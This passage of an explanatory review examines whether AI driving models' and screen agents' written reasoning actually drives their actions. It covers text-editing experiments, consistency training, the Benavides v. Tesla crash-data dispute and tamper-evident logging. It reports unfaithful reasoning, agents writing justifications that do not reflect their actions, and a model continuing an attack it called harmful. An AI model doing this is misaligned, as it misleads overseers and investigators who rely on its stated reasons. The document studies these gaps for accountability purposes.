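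Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. False sentences moved its path in all three tests, but deleting its own sentence moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did. The sentence can evidently steer the path, but the original one added almost nothing that the decoder could not get elsewhere. In an investigation, a text edit that moves the path proves only that a different sentence would have changed it. Deleting the logged sentence comes closer to testing whether that sentence made a difference, though an empty sentence is itself an unusual input.

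Manalu and colleagues also checked unedited outputs in which the model's text described an upcoming move to the left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, close to the half expected by chance.

The comparison is probably too harsh on the Alpamayo models. NVIDIA's labels define a nudge as a temporary shift before the car returns to its place in the lane, so after 6.4 seconds the car could be on either side, depending on how the road bends. AutoVLA's left and right paths typically ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests many were turns or lane changes. Measuring the largest sideways shift relative to the lane would be a fairer test of a nudge.

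### When text and action agree without a link

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, June 2026) tested ORION and the two Alpamayo models in the driving simulator CARLA. It first compared what each model wrote about its speed with what the model planned to do. Text and action counted as agreeing if they shared at least one plausible interpretation.

ORION looked best by this measure, with agreement between 74% and 100% depending on the situation and the distance to the hazard. Alpamayo-1.5's agreement fell to 13% when it was 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car in its lane. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such drops to timing, with the text still calling for braking after the automated car had already slowed to a crawl.

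They then replaced the text. From ORION, they took a passage it had written at a moment when it braked, and inserted it at every step of a run on an empty road. Two variants show whether the meaning of the passage mattered:

| Text given to ORION | Steps with a shorter planned path | Average change 3 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The original passage | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
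| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

The text affected ORION's path, but evidently not through its meaning. Of the passages the researchers wrote themselves, only an instruction to accelerate made ORION brake more. ORION's text and actions agree because both respond to the same scene.

Alpamayo-1.5's planned path changed with the meaning of the text. On the empty road, text about a pedestrian shortened its 2-second planned path by 0.35 metres, text about a car shortened it by 0.39 metres, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. The effect built up as the model drove, and after 5.9 seconds of text about a car that didn't exist, it was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been.

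Nguyen and colleagues also placed obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text stating that the road was clear. Alpamayo-1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped for a car that filled the lane. Without the false text, it stopped every time. Four runs per condition are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the results suggest that the text has more influence when the obstacle is less prominent in the image.

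### Why the studies reach different verdicts

The two studies agree on ORION even though they used different scenes and edits, so the weak influence of its text is probably a property of the model.

Two papers seem to contradict each other on Alpamayo-1.5. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen and colleagues call the model's text "strongly causal", while Manalu and colleagues conclude that driving models' reasoning is only weakly coupled to their behaviour. Much of the difference comes from how they scale the effects they measure. *VLADriveBench* divides the average change in the path by how much the change varies, so a small but consistent effect scores highly. Manalu and colleagues divide by the effect of blanking every camera, which is so drastic that most other effects look small in comparison.

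The results are closer when measured in metres. If the 0.39 metres after 2 seconds came from constant extra braking, it would grow to about 4 metres after 6.4 seconds. In Manalu and colleagues' real driving scenes, rewriting the decision moved the end of the path by about 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did. The edits differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

The scenario may explain the remaining difference. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real roads, and simulated images differ from its training data, which probably makes it rely more on text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their effect sizes as upper limits.

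Results also appear to conflict on how much the text reveals about the action. In November, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Same, Act Differently*, gave only Alpamayo's sentences to a separate language model, which had to predict whether the planned path would come to a stop. It was right for 84.3% of 1,181 clips, while always guessing "keeps moving" would have been right for 75.5%. Its accuracy was far better than the chance-level result for left and right, but that result concerned steering rather than stopping. The path came to a stop in 63.6% of the clips where the language model predicted a stop, and in 5.8% of those where it predicted that the car would continue.

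The sentences are also too general to determine the action. The 1,181 clips had 258 different sentences, and 36.9% of clips shared their sentence with a clip that had the opposite outcome. One sentence about keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead appeared in 245 clips, with planned distances from 10 to 208 metres. An investigator who finds this sentence in a log learns very little about the car's planned movement. Feng and colleagues also showed that deliberately altering the images can change the path without changing the text.

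Foutter and colleagues' July study instead examined whether better driving goes with better reasoning. An annotator compared 200 outputs from Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often became more accurate even where the text stayed much the same or became worse. This comparison doesn't measure how far the text influences the path in a particular scene, so it is compatible with both of the other conclusions about Alpamayo-1.5.

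### Training the words and the movement to match

Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio to detect contradictions. It checks five links: from the scene to its description, from the description to the justification, from the justification to the decision, and from both the decision and the justification to the path. They then rewarded a driving model for passing these checks as well as for planning accurate paths. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, the results were:

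| Training | All five links consistent | Justification fits the path | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 43.2% | 6.12 |
| Reward for accurate paths | 43.4% | 59.1% | 4.17 |
| Reward for reasoning like the expert annotations | 57.5% | 64.8% | 4.28 |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 61.4% | 71.1% | 4.32 |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent outputs, but its path error was about 4% higher than with the accuracy reward alone. The consistency measurement favours it somewhat, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was used both to label the critic's training data and to judge the final outputs. The planner may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates as consistent. In checks on 100 outputs, Gemini's judgments matched those of the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link.

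The gain in unusual situations is much less certain. Foutter and colleagues added hazards such as fires and oncoming vehicles to 66 scenes, and report that their planner responded with matching text and action 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo-1.5. That ratio is based on about five scenes for their planner (7.6%) and three for Alpamayo-1.5 (4.6%).

Another approach steers the model while it runs, without changing the model itself. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a robot model that writes a plan, proposes several sequences of movements, and scores each by whether its result would satisfy the plan. The movement then depends on the text, since a different plan could lead to a different sequence. But if the proposals are all nearly the same, the plan has little effect on the movement, and if the plan is based on a misreading of the scene, the robot will carry out the mistake more reliably.

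The driving model MindDrive shows the problem of similar proposals. Its language model chooses among seven candidate paths, but on 86% of the 3,434 frames tested, all seven amounted to the same speed decision. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) reports that MindDrive's stated decision differed from its planned path on 83.5% of frames. That figure depends on distinguishing four decisions: stop, slow down, keep speed and accelerate. The mismatch was 19.8% when the comparison counted only whether the model yielded.

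Commit2Drive replaces the choice among candidates with a commitment, in which the language model states one of the four decisions and a target, such as a speed to reach or a distance in which to stop. A lookup table turns the commitment into a code for the planner that contains nothing from the language model's internal activations. In training, the planner receives the same scene several times with different permitted decisions, each paired with its own correct path. The planner can't produce the right path from the scene alone, so it has to use the decision.

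The results are strong, but only for the narrow link between decision and planned path. On the same validation frames, the mismatch between the two was 0.4% for Commit2Drive and 66.4% for MindDrive. When a different decision was forced, Commit2Drive's path followed it on at least 99% of frames, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. Removing the alternative paths had the largest effect, raising the mismatch from 2% to 25%.

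Binding the planner didn't make it drive worse. In the researchers' own runs, Commit2Drive completed 55.9% of simulated routes and MindDrive 46.6%, though MindDrive's published figure is 55.1%. Each step took about 260 milliseconds to compute, up from 246.

The car's actual motion still differed from the stated decision on 52.4% of frames. The planned path covers 3 seconds, but the model replaces it long before they are over. Suppose the model decides to slow from 10 to 7 metres per second. Half a second later, after a pedestrian steps back, it decides to keep its current speed. The car may have slowed only to 9.5 metres per second by then. An investigator who compared the first decision with the next 3 seconds of motion would see a contradiction, although the car followed each decision while it applied.

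### Better evidence, or only more consistent

Training can make a model's text and path agree either by making the path follow the text or by making the text better predict a path the model would choose anyway. For example, two cars might both write "slow down" and then slow down in 95 of 100 scenes. If researchers change the text to "keep speed" in those 95 scenes, one car might still slow down in 93 of them and the other in only 10. Both cars had the same consistency score, but the text strongly affected only the second car's speed.

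Pinocchio rewards consistency, and Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass all five checks while computing its path without using the text. Their main tests measure consistency and reactions to added hazards, but don't replace the text to see whether the path changes. Text from a model trained with Pinocchio is easier to use as a forecast because it contradicts the path less often, but it has not yet been shown to be a better explanation. One rival training method altered the reasoning and rewarded the model according to the effect. It raised overall consistency to only 43.9%, about the same as rewarding accurate paths alone, so training a model's reasoning to influence its path may not have the same result as training for consistency.

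Some evidence suggests that consistency training can also increase the description's influence on the action. In *VLADriveBench*, text edits had three to five times as much effect on Alpamayo-1.5 as on Alpamayo-R1, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the newer model's extra reinforcement learning. But they note that it also has a stronger language model and more training data, which could explain part of the difference. Like Manalu and colleagues, they treat the released version of Alpamayo-R1 as having had no reinforcement learning, although NVIDIA's paper describes a reinforcement learning stage.

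Commit2Drive has the stronger case for providing better evidence because its developers tested it by forcing decisions. If its log contains "slow to 3 metres per second", an investigator can be fairly confident that this instruction shaped the planned speed. The test does not show why the language model chose to slow down. The logged reason could cite a pedestrian when the decision depended on the brake lights ahead, and only editing the image or the reported facts would reveal this.

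A closer link between the text and the action also carries a safety risk. The false text that led Alpamayo-1.5 to hit simulated pedestrians would probably have had less effect on a model that ignores what it writes. Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off in which text that influences the action is more useful to an investigator, but errors in the text can cause accidents.

### The same question for agents on a screen

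Few studies seem to have tested computer-using agents in this way. Most of the evidence comes from comparing what an agent writes with what it does, without changing either. In the UK AI Security Institute's replays, for example, Mythos 5 often continued an attack that it had described as harmful in answer to a separate question.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, examined phone-using agents that write a thought before each tap. A second model inferred the action that each thought implied. They counted an execution gap when the thought implied the right action but the agent took a different one, and a reasoning gap when the agent took the right action but the thought implied a different one. Execution gaps were more common in 14 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, and remained above 10% of steps even for a model with 72 billion parameters.

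Many execution gaps may be misses, where the agent names the right button but taps beside it. The second model also saw the screenshot, so it could have picked the right button even when the thought was vague, which would inflate the count. Reasoning gaps are more worrying for an investigator, who has no reason to doubt the thought when the action succeeds. Dong and colleagues suspect that these agents learned shortcuts from screen to action during training and ignored their own reasoning.

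*Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence. GPT-5.4 had to choose an item from a list with swapped entries in 120 cases where the screenshot and the text listing of a web page disagreed. It clicked the wrong item in 65% of the cases where its stated belief followed the listing, but in only 26% of those where its stated belief followed the screenshot. The model's stated belief therefore helped to predict its click. But the two groups contained different cases, so some feature of the pages could have influenced both the belief and the click.

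Developers are also training these agents to make their actions more consistent with their stated reasoning. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) trains an agent to base its response on what the screen shows and to act as its written intention says. The agent also learns to go back or stop when the evidence is missing or contradictory. *GUI-Libra* (2026) filters its training examples to improve the match between reasoning and action. A model wrote that reasoning after being given the recorded action, much as Alpamayo's annotators had seen what the car did next. An agent trained on such examples may learn to write convincing justifications whether or not they influence its actions.

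An investigator who can insert text into the agent's output can easily edit its thoughts. *Project Ariadne* (2026) does this with language-model agents that answer questions, replacing one reasoning step with a contradictory one and letting the agent continue. In the cartridge purchase, suppose the agent wrote "no extras selected" and placed the order straight away in 34 of 40 replays. The investigator keeps the screenshot but changes the thought to "a monthly subscription is selected", and the agent places the order in 5 of 40. With the thought deleted, it places the order in 33 of 40. The agent would have acted on a correct thought, but its false one probably didn't cause the purchase, since it would usually have placed the order without writing anything. Correcting how the agent reads the box, or requiring it to report the box's state before it clicks, would then be more useful than training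 it to act on its thoughts.

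## Who holds the record, and whether it can be trusted

Replays, heat maps and text edits depend on recorded inputs, which the company under investigation usually holds. Regulators' understanding of the San Francisco crash depended on what Cruise showed them. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, the plaintiffs spent 17 months trying to get data that Tesla said it had never received.

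### The missing snapshot in Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he was travelling at about 62 mph when he bent down to look for his dropped phone. The car crossed a junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

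After a crash, a Tesla normally compiles its Autopilot data into a package called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can use the snapshot to make an "augmented video", which adds what the software detected and planned to the camera footage. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how one snapshot went missing. When the plaintiffs asked for crash data in May 2023, Tesla found footage from the forward camera and diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. It had searched its servers using the identifier for the car's Autopilot computer and the identifier for the trip. Both searches returned nothing, so Tesla concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot, although a missing index entry would have produced the same results.

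The car sent the snapshot to Tesla within moments of the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's server confirmed receipt and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do. A member of the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla probably deleted the server copy later. This is hard to reconcile with the judge's statement that Tesla had the snapshot on its servers all along, unless the deletion was incomplete.

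The car's copy was nearly lost too. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding that the computer had transmitted data that day. Switching it on was risky because a deleted file's contents usually stay on a computer until the space is reused, and starting up can trigger software updates that overwrite them.

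In 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, opposed Tesla's proposal to switch on the Autopilot computer. He worked instead from a forensic copy, an exact duplicate of its stored data. Within minutes he found the crash data marked for deletion, along with Tesla's confirmation that it had received the snapshot. He used the data to make an augmented video, which the jury later saw.

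The table combines the detections in that video with a claim by the plaintiffs about separate log data. The times are based on an assumed constant speed of 62 mph.

| Detection | Distance | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary SUV, by radar (plaintiffs' claim) | Over 350 feet (107 m) | Over 3.8 s |
| Vehicle, in the video | About 170 feet (52 m) | 1.9 s |
| Pedestrian, in the video | About 116 feet (35 m) | 1.3 s |

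Hard braking at 7 to 8 metres per second squared would stop a car from that speed in 48 to 55 metres. A car that braked immediately at the first detection shown in the video might therefore just have stopped in time. Braking at the radar reading would have left about twice the distance needed, though a radar signal from a stationary object doesn't mean the system had recognised a hazard. The video also shows that the car's planned path ran straight through the SUV.

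Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the video helped the company because it showed that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The detection distances don't show whether he had time, since a driver might notice the signs and reflectors at the end of the road well before the software detects a vehicle. In a later motion, Tesla (2025) said that McGee had his foot on the accelerator and that the car had warned him it would not apply cruise-control braking. The lack of braking is therefore weak evidence that the software missed the SUV, and an investigator needs the driver's inputs as well as the detections.

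The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to decide the case in their favour as a penalty. She refused in April 2025, finding that Tesla had been negligent, but she was not persuaded that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy the data. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and analysing the snapshot and video. News coverage has linked the case to a much harsher order from October 2025, but CleanTechnica (2025) attributes that order to a Florida state judge. *Benavides* was in federal court, so the order apparently came from another lawsuit.

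In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, which made its share of the compensation about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked for a new trial, arguing that the dispute over the data had inflamed the jury and was irrelevant to whether the car was defective. The dispute's effect on the verdict is uncertain. Two experts interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), one of them Koopman, focused on Autopilot's availability on unsuitable roads and its weak monitoring of drivers. They did not suggest that the alleged deletion had inflamed the jury.

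Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief in July asking the appeals court to overturn the judgment or reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) describes a similar brief from business groups and lists the appeal as pending.

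### How a hash chain reveals an edit

A recovered log may have been altered. A hash chain lets outsiders check whether anyone has changed the log since the recorder wrote it.

The recorder first computes a hash of each image. It puts this hash in a record with the time, the software's detections or actions, and the hash of the previous record. Then it hashes the whole record and signs the result with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can produce a new one. For record $n$,

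$$c_n = H\big(t_n,\ H(\text{image}_n),\ d_n,\ c_{n-1}\big), \qquad s_n = \mathrm{Sign}(c_n)$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $t_n$ the time, $d_n$ the detections or actions, $c_n$ the record's hash and $s_n$ its signature. With SHA-256, a common hash function, each hash has 64 characters. The made-up ones below have four.

Suppose Molly's car writes three records. Later, someone at its maker changes "pedestrian" to "litter bin" in record 2.

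| Record | Image hash | Detection or action | Previous hash, as stored | Record's original hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7c1e | No objects | 0000 | a41f | a41f |
| 2 | 09d3 | Pedestrian, changed to litter bin | a41f | 5b92 | e7c0 |
| 3 | f268 | Full braking requested | 5b92 | 83da | 83da |

The edit changes record 2's hash to e7c0, but record 3 still contains 5b92, so the two no longer match. Record 2's signature fails as well. If the editor corrects the link in record 3, that record's hash changes too and its signature fails, and the same happens to every later record. Replacing the image in record 2 can also be detected, because the new image won't have the hash 09d3. If someone deletes record 2, record 3 refers to a record that doesn't exist.

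Deleting record 3, however, leaves the chain valid, because no later record refers to it. Someone with the private key could also rewrite all three records and sign them again. An outsider needs an independent copy of the latest hash to detect either change. If the car had sent 83da to a regulator straight after the crash, a shortened or rewritten chain would end in a different hash.

Shah and Kathrotia describe a similar system for AI agents, the Agent Flight Recorder. It combines the hashes of many actions into one hash and can publish the result on a public ledger. In tests on synthetic data, it detected edits, deletions, reordering and competing versions of the same history. Logging each event took about 48 microseconds, so delay is a poor reason not to use such a chain.

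Shah and Kathrotia's design protects the log from the agent and from attackers who influence what the agent reads, but explicitly not from an operator who can rewrite the stored log. That's reasonable for a company investigating its own agent, but in a lawsuit the operator may be the defendant, so an outsider needs to hold a hash of the log.

In *Benavides*, such a hash would have shown in 2023 that a snapshot existed, and the plaintiffs could have used it to check the recovered copy. But they would still have needed the car's computer to get the snapshot itself.

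### What a valid chain leaves open

An intact hash chain is good evidence that nobody has changed the stored image since the recorder hashed it, but it doesn't establish that the model received that image. For example, if a computer-using agent's controlling program hashed the full-size screenshot but sent the model a smaller copy, every link and signature would still be valid.

The program should therefore hash the image at the last step before it reaches the model. With a hosted model, that step may happen on the provider's servers. The provider could resize the image, hash the result and return the signed hash, but an investigator would have to trust the provider's software to hash the same image it passes to the model.

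A faulty or compromised recorder can also sign false data from the start. If a camera freezes, the recorder may sign the same frame repeatedly, each time with a new timestamp. A chain also can't reveal an event that the recorder never registered. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that their design doesn't solve the problem of agents acting through unlogged channels or of attackers flooding the recorder with events.

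### Privacy and what it costs an investigator

A complete perception log also contains a lot about people who have nothing to do with the incident. A car's cameras record pedestrians' faces and who walks into a clinic. A care robot may film someone getting dressed, and its microphones can pick up family arguments. Screenshots from a computer-using agent may show passwords, bank balances or a patient's test results, even if the agent only had to book an appointment.

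Each way of protecting these people takes something from an investigator:

| Method | What the investigator keeps | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction, such as blurring faces or password fields | The general scene and the positions of objects | Details under the blur, and the exact input for a replay |
| Storing only hashes | A way to check a copy that someone else kept | Everything visible, if no copy exists |
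| Short retention | The full evidence for incidents reported quickly | Everything, for incidents discovered late |
| Controlled access to the full record | The full evidence | Time, and independence from whoever grants access |

Redaction can interfere with the question under investigation. If the recorder blurs Molly's face and the detector fails to find a pedestrian in the blurred footage, the blur may be the reason. In a screen recording, a black box over the password field hides whether the agent typed the password there or in the search field. Redaction also changes the image's hash, so a checker can't tell whether the editor blurred only the face.

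Hashing the image in tiles helps with the last problem. The recorder divides the frame into, say, 100 squares, hashes each one together with a secret random number, and signs the list of hashes. Someone can later remove the three squares that show a face but keep their hashes. The other 97 squares remain verifiable, and the secret numbers prevent anyone from testing guesses about the removed squares.

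Plain hashes are vulnerable to guessing. An eight-digit patient number has only 100 million possible values, so an ordinary laptop can hash them all within minutes and find the match. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest keyed hashes for identifiers, which can't be guessed this way without the secret key. For images, they suggest cropping or redacting before storage.

Short retention protects people if nobody needs the data, but serious disputes often start late. Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla two years after the crash and asked for the crash data two years after that. Deleting everything after a week, the default for one business agent's screenshots, would have left them nothing. A better rule is to delete routine footage quickly but suspend deletion automatically after a collision or a complaint. Even this fails if nobody notices the incident before the footage is deleted. For agents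 with long-term memory, Shah and Kathrotia note that if text from an old session enters the memory, the original must be kept as long as the memory, or investigators can't trace where the text came from.

Controlled access preserves the most evidence, so it is usually the best choice for recordings of actual incidents, as long as the company isn't the only one deciding who gets access. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he could not recover data the same way from a car that crashed today. Tighter access can protect drivers' privacy, but it also blocks the method that got the plaintiffs their evidence.

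One solution is to encrypt the record and split the key between the company and an independent body, so that neither can read it alone. Shah and Kathrotia describe a national system for identifying AI agents that similarly divides the information about an agent's owner between two public agencies. An investigator needs a separate legal order for each. For crash data, the independent body should also hold a copy of the encrypted file, because its half of the key is no use if the company loses the only copy.

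### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires logs from systems it classes as high-risk, but in most cases the logs don't have to contain perceptual data. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the organisation using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, require something different.

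The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment, postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses listed in the act, such as sorting job applications, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Cars have their own approval rules, including the UN's requirements for recorders, and machinery will get separate rules under the Machinery Regulation.

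Suppose a computer-using agent opens job applications in a browser and rejects one because it misread a date in a shrunken screenshot. Its provider might argue that a log entry such as "application 214 rejected, 10:32" is enough. A regulator could reply that Article 12 requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and that nobody can trace this error without the screenshot. Article 12 does not settle whether the screenshot must be kept, and it does not mention hashes or signatures.

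It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from street cameras with a watchlist. Logs from these systems must include the input data that led to a match. An investigator could then examine the image behind a mistaken identification, but might find no image of a person the system failed to recognise.

Access to the logs is also limited. Under Article 21, a competent authority can obtain them from the provider with a reasoned request, but the article gives the rejected applicant no such right.
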